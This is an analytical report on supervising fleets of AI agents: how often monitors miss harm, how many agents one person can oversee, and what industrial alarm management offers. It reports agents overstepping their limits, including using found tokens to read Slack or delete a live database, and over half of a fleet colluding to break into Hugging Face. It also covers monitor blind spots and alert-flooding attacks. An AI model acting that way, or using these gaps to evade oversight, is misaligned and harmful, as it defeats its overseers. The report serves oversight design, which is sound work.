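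How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it misses the same records as the first. If each misses 10% of harmful records and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second instead misses half of what the first missed, both miss 5%. The nuclear handbook made the same kind of allowance for two operators who share a control room. A monitor from another developer, or one that reads internal signals instead of text, is likely to share fewer errors with the first, though it may make more of its own.

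### How to count misses

A monitor raises no alert for a harmful record it misses, so to count misses, a company has to find harmful records some other way and check whether the monitor flagged them.

The most direct method is to plant cases. Staff write or generate records in which an agent does something harmful, mix them with real ones and count how many reach a person. The number of cases matters. If a monitor catches all of *n* planted cases, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as

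3 / *n*

so a perfect score on 100 cases rules out a miss rate above about 3%. To rule out one above 0.1% would take 3,000 cases. Planted cases also provide a regular test signal, because a monitor that suddenly catches none has probably stopped working.

The method's weakness is that the cases have to resemble what real agents would do. Khullar and colleagues warn that testing a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other models or people can make it look more reliable than it is, because the bias they found mostly appears when a model judges what it has just produced. A company that lets agents check their own work should therefore test that checking on work the agents produced themselves.

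OpenAI has tested safeguards on real failures. After pausing internal use of its long-running model because of unwanted actions, it replayed a small set of the situations in which they had occurred, with new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI published no catch rate, and a replayed agent doesn't always repeat its original actions. Replays also cover only failures that somebody has already noticed.

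In March, OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported. This is reassuring about obvious misbehaviour, but less so about misbehaviour that employees would also be unlikely to notice.

Reading a random sample of the records that the monitor passed as harmless can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant. This works poorly for rare harm, though. In the example with one harmful record in 100,000 and a monitor that catches 90%, about one in a million of the unflagged records is harmful. Reading 3,000 of them, at three minutes each, would take a team 150 hours and almost certainly turn up nothing. That result would show only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful, which still allows for up to about 10,000 harmful records among ten million. The readers would also miss some of the harmful records in their sample.

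A better sample would include more records where harm is likely to be serious, such as those where an agent deletes data, changes permissions or uses a password. A slower, more expensive AI reader could also go through a much larger sample and report what it finds. But it could share the first monitor's blind spots, so people should read some of the records that neither system flagged.

These methods mostly measure whether the monitor judges a record correctly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators also check whether the monitor covers enough of the agents' activity and whether its flags lead to the right escalation and review. OpenAI's March figure for coverage was 99.9% of internal coding traffic. If the remaining 0.1% were random, it would hardly matter next to a monitor that misses several percent. It matters much more if the unread records come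 from unusual setups, or if an agent can influence which records the monitor gets. Outside evaluators found gaps in coverage that year, including Rein and Kaufman (2026) in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### Better detection, less understanding

The case for machine review is strong where both machines and people have been tested. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while its human testers blocked 13.6%. Waiting for people also slows agents down. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds. If a company required human review of everything, its agents would probably be slow and its reviewers would probably approve actions carelessly.

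Pistillo and colleagues think this reasoning leads to nobody being able to oversee the agents. People see only what other AI systems select for them, and there is so much of it that they either approve it without much thought or hand the review to more agents. As agents also begin to choose which questions to work on, people may lose track of the agents' goals. OpenAI itself has warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand." If the agents help build and test the next generation of models, a fault that the monitors miss could pass into future monitors.

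Pistillo and colleagues rely heavily on how little people review, which is weak evidence on its own. People would also have almost nothing to review if the agents behaved well and the filter worked perfectly, and the percentage reviewed falls whenever a company adds harmless work. It also leaves out the researchers and engineers who set the agents' tasks and look at the results. According to the report itself, people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions.

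Their worry about understanding is harder to dismiss, because catching more problems doesn't resolve it. Someone has to judge whether an alert is real, choose the response and recognise when the monitor has gone wrong. This requires knowing what the agents normally do, and a person who sees seven alerts a day learns mostly about their unusual behaviour.

A company could use some of the time the monitor saves to build that knowledge. At half an hour each, 6.6 alerts take 3.3 hours of an eight-hour day. Reading four complete records, chosen at random, with the same care would take another two hours and keep the reviewer just under 70% utilisation. The sample would almost never include a rare disaster, but after a few months the reviewer would have read several hundred examples of ordinary work to compare new alerts with.

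## How many agents does the evidence allow one person?

An overseer can have too much work, get too many alerts at once, or miss an important alert. Each of these problems limits how many agents one person can supervise, and the lowest limit applies. Some of the inputs for calculating these limits have been measured, and the rest have to be assumed.

### The workload ceiling

At 70% utilisation, an overseer has 42 minutes an hour for required tasks. If each agent sends *a* alerts or approval prompts an hour and each takes *m* minutes to handle, one person can supervise at most

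*N* = 0.7 × 60 / (*a* × *m*)

agents. Suppose each agent asks for twenty approvals an hour and each takes a minute. Then *N* = 42/20 = 2.1, or about two agents. If each agent instead sends one ten-minute alert every ten hours, *N* is 42.

Both examples are illustrative, but twenty interruptions an hour is realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan et al. of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At 200 steps an hour, an agent takes ten steps in three minutes, so a person who intervenes every ten steps does so twenty times an hour.

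If each agent sends 200 prompts an hour and each prompt takes ten seconds to handle, one person can supervise 1.3 agents. A sandbox that removes 84% of the prompts, the reduction Anthropic reported, raises this to about eight.

With a monitor that flags few records, the overseer's time hardly limits how many agents one person can supervise. OpenAI's monitor sent people 10 to 100 alerts per million records. Assuming an agent produces six records an hour and each alert takes half an hour to investigate, one person has time for the alerts from at least 2,300 agents. The other two ceilings then set the limit.

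All these numbers are lower if the overseer also gives the agents their tasks, because that work has to fit into the same 42 minutes. They are also lower if the agents work while the overseer sleeps. An agent that runs around the clock produces 24 hours of alerts for an eight-hour shift, which cuts 42 agents to 14. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, or nearly nine hours for every hour of a normal shift.

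### Why ten alerts in ten minutes is too many

The control-room limit of ten alarms in ten minutes can't replace this calculation, because it assumes each alarm takes seconds to handle. The professional operators in the Louisiana experiments averaged 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, according to Chemical Processing, so ten alarms took them about three to four minutes. If each alert takes three minutes, ten take half an hour, and an overseer who got that many every ten minutes would fall 20 minutes further behind each time.

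The limit can carry over to supervising agents only as an amount of work. Someone who spends three to four minutes in every ten on alerts can handle about one three-minute alert every ten minutes, or one ten-minute alert every half hour. Even that rate may be too high, since a well-designed alarm has a known cause and response, while an overseer often has to work out whether an alert means anything is wrong.

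### How often should agents ask?

The alert rate is partly a design choice. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. It can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

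Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If *p* is the probability that the answer is in the records and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there, the chance of success after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% on the first try, 21% on the second, 14% on the third and 8% on the fourth. At some point the agent does better to ask the person. When to ask also depends on how long the person will take to answer and what the other agents are waiting for. Wang and colleagues show that, for this reason, no rule that ranks each agent's question separately can be optimal. Their rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions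 by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask its overseer questions early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answers. Asking early can therefore be best for the work but increase the overseer's load.

The model assumes that every answer from the person or the records is correct, and it covers only gaps the agent knows about. The PocketOS agent could have searched or asked about the credential mismatch, but it had no question about the volume it was deleting. Wang and colleagues mention that when staffing is tight, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents call for help. This saves staff time but leaves the agents to settle more doubtful cases alone.

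An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each review takes equally long, one person can supervise about a third more agents of the second kind.

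### The surge ceiling

An overseer with little to do on average can still have too much in a bad half hour, as Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco power cut. Suppose a share *s* of the agents raise alerts together, each alert takes *m* minutes, and harm follows after *T* minutes. An overseer who handles the alerts one at a time gets to the last one in time only if the number of agents is at most

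*N* = *T* / (*m* × *s*)

If harm takes thirty minutes, each alert takes five minutes to handle, and half the fleet needs help at once, the ceiling is 12 agents. These inputs are also illustrative, but in one real test more than half the agents caused trouble together. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) describes 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them (58%) then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If 58% of the fleet needed help, the ceiling would fall from 12 agents to 10.

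Agents that can't communicate may be less likely to misbehave together, but they can still depend on the same login service. If it fails, every agent may need help. In that case, if each alert takes ten minutes, one person can supervise at most three agents.

The 30 minutes start when the problem does, but the overseer may not notice it immediately. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones lost an average of 264 seconds because the operator didn't realise they needed help. A similar delay would leave the overseer fewer than 26 of the 30 minutes, enough for 10 agents instead of 12.

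The formula gives 0.03 agents per person for the database that was deleted in nine seconds. No ratio of agents to people would have been low enough to prevent the deletion, so the company needed to block it or require approval first.

A monitor that can pause an agent, like the one OpenAI uses for its long-running models, can raise the ceiling. If a paused agent does no further harm, *T* becomes the time the company can manage without that agent's work. If that time is four hours instead of thirty minutes, the ceiling rises from 12 agents to 96. This holds only if the monitor catches the problem in time and the pause is harmless, which it was not for the robotaxis that stopped in the street.

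A shared cause can also save time if the overseer recognises it. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find the failed login service and one minute to restart each agent. The remaining twenty minutes are enough to restart 20 agents, so if half the fleet is affected, the overseer can handle a fleet of 40. An overseer who treats each alert as a separate problem, as the operators at Toledo did, doesn't save this time.

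### The reliability ceiling

An overseer with plenty of time can still miss things. Let *F* be the number of failures a year that a company will tolerate from one person's agents, *e* the number of serious errors each agent makes in a year, and *q* the chance that an error gets past the overseer. Then

*N* = *F* / (*e* × *q*)

With one tolerated failure, two errors per agent and a 10% chance of a miss, the ceiling is five agents.

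The 10% comes from the chemical industry's convention for a well-designed alarm. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper by the safety consultancy exida, gives a more detailed scale. It allows a 1% failure rate only where staff have practised the response until it is automatic, which it says most plants rarely achieve. If a plant doesn't meet all the conditions for a normal operator response, the paper assumes the operator will always fail. With the same two errors per agent, the ceiling would be 50 agents at a 1% failure rate and half an agent at 100%.

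Approval prompts are much closer to the bottom of this scale. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 86% of dangerous commands, which gives

*N* = 1 / (2 × 0.86) ≈ 0.6

At a miss rate of 86%, even a single agent would exceed the limit, with an expected 1.7 failures a year, so assigning fewer agents to each person can't solve the problem. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the same commands, which raises the maximum to about 4.5 agents.

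The number of serious errors is harder to estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts from a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an agent assigned to investigate duplicate notifications found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The table assumes that an agent does 2,000 tasks a year, or eight each working day.

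| Model | Tasks with a serious flag | Serious errors per agent-year | Ceiling at a 10% miss rate | Ceiling at an 86% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 (0.135%) | 2.7 | 3.7 agents | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 (0.063%) | 1.3 | 8.0 agents | 0.9 |

The newer model doubles the ceiling, but an overseer who misses 86% of errors still can't supervise one agent to this standard.

Many of the flagged actions would have caused no lasting damage, so the real ceiling may be higher. It could also be lower, because the monitor could have missed errors and Astra may have behaved better than usual in the 9.6% of tasks where its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. The ceiling depends even more on the figure of 2,000 tasks a year, which a company can replace with a count of its own agents' tasks. An agent that does 80 tasks a day would make about 12.5 serious errors a year, and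 the ceiling would fall from eight agents to 0.8.

The reliability ceiling mostly limits how many agents a company can run in total. Hiring more overseers does not solve this problem, because their failures add up. If twenty people each supervise five agents and each group has one failure a year, the company has twenty failures a year. A company that can tolerate only one a year can run only five agents, however many overseers it hires, unless they also reduce the share of errors missed.

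### When more review lets more danger through

The three formulas treat the miss rate as fixed, but people may miss more as they review more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what would happen. Fixed rules gave risk scores to the clear cases among 125 agent actions, and a language model scored the rest. Actions below a threshold ran without review, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer who got tired. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action after *ℓ* reviews is

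*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, catches 60% of dangerous ones after 45 reviews, and catches only 20% from the 65th review onwards.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is sent |
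|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action was worse than sending only some. When 64% are sent, the reviewer reads 80 actions instead of 125. Some dangerous actions then run unchecked, but the reviewer catches enough of the other dangerous ones to more than offset this.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. He assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even after a break, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers did get worse later, which supports the idea that reviewers decline, but not his particular curve.

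The advice to send about two thirds of actions shouldn't be copied either. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions, also about two thirds, as needing approval or blocking. Where only one action in a thousand is harmful, the best share to send is probably much smaller.

Those labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers may disagree less. Still, a company has to decide what counts as a serious error before it can measure how many such errors its overseers miss.

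If people tire roughly as Turan assumes, the workload ceiling allows too many agents when a person has to approve their actions. An overseer has time for two agents that each make twenty approval requests an hour. But after just over an hour and a half, those agents will have made 65 requests, and Turan's reviewer would be missing four out of five dangerous actions.

### A range for each way of supervising

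The table combines the three ceilings for a company that tolerates one serious failure a year from each overseer's agents. The ranges show the results under plausible assumptions and are not statistical margins of error.

| Way of supervising | Workload ceiling | Surge ceiling | Reliability ceiling | Agents per person | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 1 to 8 | None, because the action waits | Fewer than 1 to 5 | Fewer than 1 to 5 | Share of dangerous prompts missed |
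| Answering alerts during the work | 7 to thousands | 3 to 96 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 | Serious errors per agent-year |
| Reviewing afterwards | 34 to 56 | None, because review comes too late | Fewer than 1 to 50 | Fewer than 1 to 50 | Whether errors can be undone |

For approvals, the lower reliability figure is based on the testers' miss rate of 86% and the upper one on a miss rate of 10%, both with two serious errors per agent-year. An overseer would have to read far more carefully than the testers did to supervise five agents through approvals.

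For alerts, the low workload figure assumes that each agent raises two alerts an hour and that each alert takes three minutes. The low reliability figure uses the older model's error rate and a monitor that flags 89% of harmful actions. If the overseer takes nine out of ten of those flags seriously, the monitor and overseer together miss about 20% of harmful actions. The high reliability figure uses the newer model's error rate and a combined miss rate of 10%.

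The workload figures for later review assume ten minutes a day or half an hour a week per agent. An overseer who reads the record after an irreversible error can't prevent it, so *q* is 1. With two such errors per agent-year, even one agent is too many. If backups and narrow permissions reduce these errors to one per 50 agent-years, one person can supervise 50 agents. Most of the safety then comes from the backups and permissions, and the overseer's main job is to check that they still work.

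The number of failures a company tolerates can matter as much as any of these inputs. If it accepts ten failures a year from each overseer's agents, the reliability ceiling for alerts rises to between 19 and 80 agents. The overall range becomes 3 to 80, and its lower end now depends on how many agents need help at once.

### Rules of thumb

Published rules of thumb range from two to 50 agents per person. One way to compare them is to divide the 42 minutes available each hour by the number of agents.

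Davenport thinks people can oversee only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten," which leaves a little over four minutes an hour for each agent. He gives no measurement. He argues that nobody can keep track of everything a larger group does, and he wants governments to outlaw large swarms. But people can't read everything that even one busy agent does, so ten is too many by that standard. For someone who only answers alerts and can tolerate one failure a year, his limit is close to the range of two to eight.

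The consultancy McKinsey is far more optimistic. Its article *The agentic organization* claims that two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 specialised agents that run a whole process, such as taking on a new customer. That is 10 to 50 agents per person, which leaves between 50 seconds and about four minutes an hour for each. The article attributes the figure to the firm's experience and doesn't report how many errors these teams catch.

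McKinsey's agents may also be smaller units than a coding agent that works alone for an hour. If a customer's application passes through twenty agents in turn, a person may have only one case to follow. But such a chain is more exposed to common-cause events, because one bad record can disrupt every agent that handles it. If all the agents raise alerts that take five minutes each to handle, and harm follows in thirty minutes, one person can handle only six, unless the team recognises that the alerts share a cause. A ratio of 50 is plausible for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but McKinsey's figure is not evidence that it is safe elsewhere.

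Several lower figures come from people who write about running agents. *Cognitive Load and Agent Supervision Limits*, a page on a wiki about nuclear control rooms, estimates that an operator can follow four to six agents in normal operation, but that even three may be too many during an upset. It cites research suggesting that people can keep about four items in mind. A good display can ease this memory limit, as Long and colleagues' tool seems to have done for developers. The separate figure for upsets is useful because a ratio that works on an average day may fail in a surge.

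*How many agents can you manage*, a blog post by an investor, reports that he can "barely manage 4 AI agents at once." Some of their tasks take 30 seconds and others 30 minutes, and he throws away half the work because the agents misinterpret his instructions. So four is the number he can keep running, but fewer agents with clearer instructions might produce as much usable work.

*How Many Can You Manage*, a guide for developers, suggests two or three agents if a person reviews every output, and ten or more if automated tests do most of the checking. Two or three fits the range for approvals. Ten or more is a reasonable estimate of workload, but it requires tests that catch the serious errors. A test of whether the code works may not reveal that an agent used a password without permission.

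Microsoft proposed a "human-agent ratio" as a business measure in April 2025, but Augment Code, which sells coding agents, points out that Microsoft gave no formula for it. Microsoft compared the ratio to the number of employees who report to one manager, and thirty employees would be too many for one manager. The comparison probably makes agents look easier to supervise than they are, because employees can often recognise their own mistakes and usually work no faster than their manager can read.

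Most people who use agents are still well below all these limits. Johnston and colleagues found that, in the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4% of the people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at its business customers never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. These figures are weekly peaks, and an overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count, so they measure how many agents people start but not how many they supervise.

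## Which alarm-management practices carry over to AI agents?

An overseer can supervise more agents if each one sends fewer alerts, if alerts take less time to settle, or if fewer errors slip past. Alarm management in industrial plants mostly tries to improve these same quantities, but few people have applied it to fleets of agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, names it as one of the fields that could help a supervisor divide attention among hundreds of agents, but doesn't work out how. Other recent work applies alarm standards to systems in which agents answer a plant's alarms. *OperAItor* (2026) puts language-model agents in charge of a simulated chemical process with 22 alarms that follow the basic concepts of ISA 18.2. The case for carrying alarm-management practices over to the supervision of agents therefore rests mainly on evidence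 from plants.

### Alert only when someone has to act

Every alarm in a plant should have a defined response. According to Human Factors 101, a website by a former HSE inspector, a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define a response to it. The control system can still log the signal or show it on a display. At Milford Haven, many high-priority alarms only gave information.

This rule applies to agents almost unchanged. Agents report that they have finished a step, retried a failed call or chosen one library over another, and few of these messages need a response. Suppose 30 agents send 120 messages an hour, of which ten need action. At three minutes each, those ten take half an hour. Dismissing the other 110 at ten seconds each takes another 18 minutes, which raises the overseer's utilisation from 50% to about 80%. Moving those 110 messages to a status page brings utilisation back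 below the 70% limit without changing how the agents behave.

Some alerts need action, but not immediately. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a physics experiment where critical alarms reach the person on call at any hour, while the others wait for business hours. A fleet of agents that works overnight could likewise wake its overseer only if harm would happen before morning. Unanswered alerts also need a rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if its approval prompt goes unanswered, and that the prompt make this clear.

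### Rationalising one alert

In rationalisation, a facilitator leads a team of operators and engineers through the list of alarms one at a time, and the team applies the same test to each. Emerson, which sells control systems, advises companies to record the cause, consequence, expected response and time to respond for each proposed alarm. Severe consequences and little time to respond justify a high priority.

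A suitable example, based on the PocketOS incident, is an alert that an agent in the staging environment has started using a token that can delete live data.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Cause | The agent's own credentials failed and it found a token with broader permissions |
| Consequence if ignored | The agent could delete or change the live database |
| Response | Pause the agent, revoke the token, check what the agent did with it, and restart the agent with a narrower one |
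| Time available | Seconds if the agent keeps running, hours if software has already paused it |
| Priority | High if the agent keeps running, medium if it is paused |

Nobody can carry out this response in seconds, so the alert is useless unless software pauses the agent first. The review should therefore result in an automatic pause, followed by a medium-priority alert for a person to investigate. Plant engineers likewise usually add an automatic shutdown when an alarm leaves the operator too little time to respond.

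A credential error alone would not pass the review, because the overseer usually has nothing to do, since the agent can report the error and stop. The system should log the error and alert the overseer only if the agent tries to get around it.

Reviewing the alerts for a fleet of agents is less work than reviewing the alarms for a plant. The unit at Milford Haven had about 2,040 alarms, which would take 340 hours to review at ten minutes each. A monitor with 30 types of alert would take 15 hours, even at half an hour per type. But an alert about "unexpected use of credentials" covers far more situations than an alarm on one tank, so its written response can't be as precise.

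### Keeping top priority rare

Under the plant standards, about 5% of the alarms that sound should be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. For an overseer with 40 alerts a day, that means two high, six medium and 32 low.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant after an hour's training. One of the four groups had an alarm list without priorities. Its members reacted more slowly than the others, opened more screens than they needed and looked for the critical alarm by trial and error. Some of the other groups also had better instructions, so priorities may not explain the whole difference. Experienced operators may know from memory which alarm matters, but an overseer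 with thirty agents on unrelated tasks usually won't, and is closer to the students in this respect.

Assigning priorities to alarms doesn't stop people from attending to the less important ones. In one scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none did. Software may therefore have to hide low-priority alerts during a surge. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* reports that plant operators prefer a chronological list when alarms are few but perform better with a prioritised one when there are many. Two vendors therefore considered a similar idea, a display that switches between the two lists automatically.

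The 5% figure is a check on the system and shouldn't become a quota. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, too many high-priority alarms mean either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that someone has assigned the priorities wrongly. A company that downgraded alerts just to reach 5% could hide a dangerous fleet of agents. Agents also shouldn't assign their own priorities, since they can misjudge what is at stake. It is safer to base each alert's priority on what the agent's action affects.

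### The few sources that cause most alerts

Engineers call alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily "bad actors," and fixing them is usually the cheapest way to improve an alarm system. In *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, Snelgar (2015) examined six months of alarms at a coal-fired power plant that had never managed its alarms. He investigated nine of the worst sources, including the level in a coal mill's reject hopper and the weight meter on a conveyor, and estimated that improvements could cut the alarm rate by 40%. This projection is plausible, given that six sources produced 47% of the alarms at Toledo before the fire.

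A company can count its agents' alerts each week by type, agent and project, and fix the most frequent ones first. Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever a test script clears its temporary folder. The company could give the script its own folder and allow deletions only there. Setting the monitor to ignore all deletions would also stop these alerts, but it would then miss the deletion of a database.

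Some of the plants' tools and targets don't suit agents. Delays and deadbands work for a measurement that hovers around its limit, but a deletion is a single event, so waiting to see whether it persists only delays the alert. It is better to send the first alert immediately and add identical ones to a counter. The IChemE Safety Centre considers an alarm system poor if its ten most frequent alarms make up more than 5% of the total. The ten most frequent of *n* types always make up at least 10/*n* of the total, so a system with fewer than 200 types can't meet this limit. For a monitor with 20 types, the share is at least 50%.

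An attacker might also flood an overseer with alerts on purpose, which plants rarely have to consider. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to a tiring reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve, but they suggest that removing unnecessary alerts also makes a fleet harder to attack.

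### One cause, one alert

In *OperAItor*'s simulated plant, as in a real one, a single equipment fault can raise several alarms at once. The agents have to find that fault instead of treating each alarm as a separate problem. Engineers can also program a control system to suppress alarms that always follow a known event, such as a compressor trip.

Agents depend on shared services, instructions and models, so one failure can set off many alerts. If 23 agents lose access to the same login service within two minutes, their supervisor should get one alert that gives the number of agents affected. Software can group alerts by service, error message and time, which is probably easier than tracing a disturbance through a refinery.

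Grouping can hide the agent that matters most. Suppose 22 of those 23 agents stop, but the other one finds someone else's password and carries on. A simple rule that groups agents by their original problem would put all 23 together. A better rule would group only the agents that also reacted in the same way and list the exception separately.

### Muting alerts for a limited time

When plant operators shelve a nuisance alarm, the shelving needs a time limit because people forget about the alarm. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for particle accelerators at Fermilab, describes an operator who bypassed an alarm and remembered only after noticing something was wrong. Operators there often keep personal lists of the alarms they bypassed. The guide recommends replacing the bypass with customisable alarms so the system keeps track of special conditions.

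Most participants in *Options, Not Clicks* pressed "Always Allow" just to make approval prompts go away. The button works like an alarm bypass with no time limit. A safer button would cover one type of action in one project, record who pressed it and why, and expire after a few hours. A shelved (temporarily silenced) alarm can sound again when the time is up if the problem is still there, but an agent's action is already over by then. The software should therefore show the overseer the actions it allowed without asking.

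Some alerts need more protection than a time limit on muting. At Toledo, an operator shelved the high-level alarms on a vessel that was about to overflow. Overseers probably shouldn't be able to mute the highest-priority alerts during an incident, or should at least need a second person's agreement.

### Can removing alerts do harm?

Operators in Sanquist and Fujita's comparison did worse with fewer alarms, perhaps because they had used even routine ones to follow the disturbance. An overseer may use routine messages from agents in the same way, for example to notice that six agents have all slowed down since lunch.

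A company can take a message off the alert list without deleting it. For example, it can keep its agents' routine messages on a searchable page, sorted by agent and service. *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display*, a study of operator performance, treats the amount of alarm reduction and the availability of alarms as separate design choices. However, messages on a separate page help only the overseers who look at it, and people who get few alerts have little reason to look. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills, but this takes up some of the time saved by cutting alerts.

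ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* says that effective alarms depend on "making the right choices", not on reaching a specific number. This fits the mixed results, since losing a repeated alarm matters far less than losing the first sign of a spreading problem. Before removing an alert, a company should therefore ask its overseers what they use it for.

### Testing changes on old records

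The IChemE Safety Centre says any alarm system gets worse over time unless it is continually managed. It wants plants to approve changes formally, and suggests first checking how the new settings would have changed the past month's or year's alarms. EPRI, a research institute for the US power industry, likewise used alarm histories from real events at US plants to develop an example of how to reduce alarms.

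Changes to alerts are easier to test with agents, because a company can keep a full record of their work. It can run a new monitor on last month's records overnight and compare it with the old one on the number of alerts and the number of planted harmful cases caught. The company needs both numbers because a change that halves the alerts but raises the share of missed errors from 10% to 20% doubles the workload ceiling but halves the reliability ceiling.

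New models, tools and permissions need review too. A new model may behave differently from the old one, so old records won't show how many alerts it will cause. A company can try it on a few agents first. Suppose three agents use the new model for five days and each does eight tasks a day, or 120 in all. If a fault occurs in 1% of tasks, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − 0.99<sup>120</sup> ≈ 70%

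A rarer fault would need a longer trial, and someone would still have to notice it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Restoring some of them after a change of model would make sense, because the evidence of reliability came from the old model.

### Measuring the worst hour

Plants should measure upsets separately from normal running, as Toledo showed. For a fleet of agents, even the number of alerts in ten minutes has limited meaning, because handling times vary so much.

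The age of the oldest unanswered alert is more useful, since an overseer can compare it with how long it takes for harm to occur. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how many reviewers approve per hour, how long they look at each one and how often they override an agent. If the queue grows while reviewers spend less time on each request, they have probably started approving without checking properly.

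*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes planning for the agents' peak behaviour and refusing to deploy them if there is too little capacity to oversee them. This is a sensible rule, but the mathematics offered for it doesn't work as a test. The framework requires

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *O*)

where *H*(*A*) measures the variety of the agents' behaviour and *H*(*O*) the variety of the oversight system. *H*(*A* | *O*) is standard notation for the variety that remains in the agents' behaviour once the state of the oversight system is known. The right-hand side is then the information that the two have in common, which can never exceed *H*(*O*). Every oversight system therefore meets the condition, including one that does nothing. A second condition in the framework multiplies human variety by the gain from tools and requires the result to be at least the variety of the agents. That condition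 can fail, but a company would first need a way to measure variety. The surge ceiling is cruder, but its inputs are minutes and numbers of agents.

### Staffing for the worst credible day

In 2001, HSE was worried that chemical companies were cutting their operating teams too far. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes a method developed for HSE to check whether the people on duty can detect a dangerous incident, diagnose it and make the process safe in time. A team that includes experienced and inexperienced operators works through eight sets of yes-or-no questions, using scenarios that cover the worst consequences and the heaviest workload. The team then grades the organisation on twelve scales, including training, fatigue and willingness to start emergency action.

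One set of questions is about an operator who leaves the control room. The team compares the longest absence with the shortest time in which a situation could become unrecoverable, then asks how an alarm would reach the operator, whether there is a backup, and whether both are reliable enough.

Suppose an overseer goes to a 45-minute meeting while agents have access to customer records. An agent could publish the records within a minute, and nobody could undo it. The arrangement fails because an alert on the overseer's phone would come too late. A second overseer would help only if they could act within that minute. The company could instead pause the agents during the meeting or remove their access to the records. Brabazon and Conlin also stress that a failed assessment doesn't necessarily mean a company needs more staff.

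The method identifies arrangements with too few people but doesn't calculate a minimum or an ideal number. People who took part in the trials found it practical and hard to manipulate, which is weaker evidence than a drop in accidents would be. SINTEF (2025) describes a comparable Norwegian method for checking whether control centres can handle a crisis. The Norwegian method dates from the 1980s and was first used for offshore oil and gas.

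Brabazon and Conlin want companies to assess any staffing change beforehand and again within six months. Six months is too long for a fleet that can double in size in a week, so each large increase should trigger a new assessment. The assessment should use a scenario that combines a fault affecting many agents at once with an unrelated problem, such as a login failure that stops half the agents while one of the others starts deleting files. Reid and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults of this kind, including unavailable agents, delayed responses and corrupted results, to see whether the whole system recovers.

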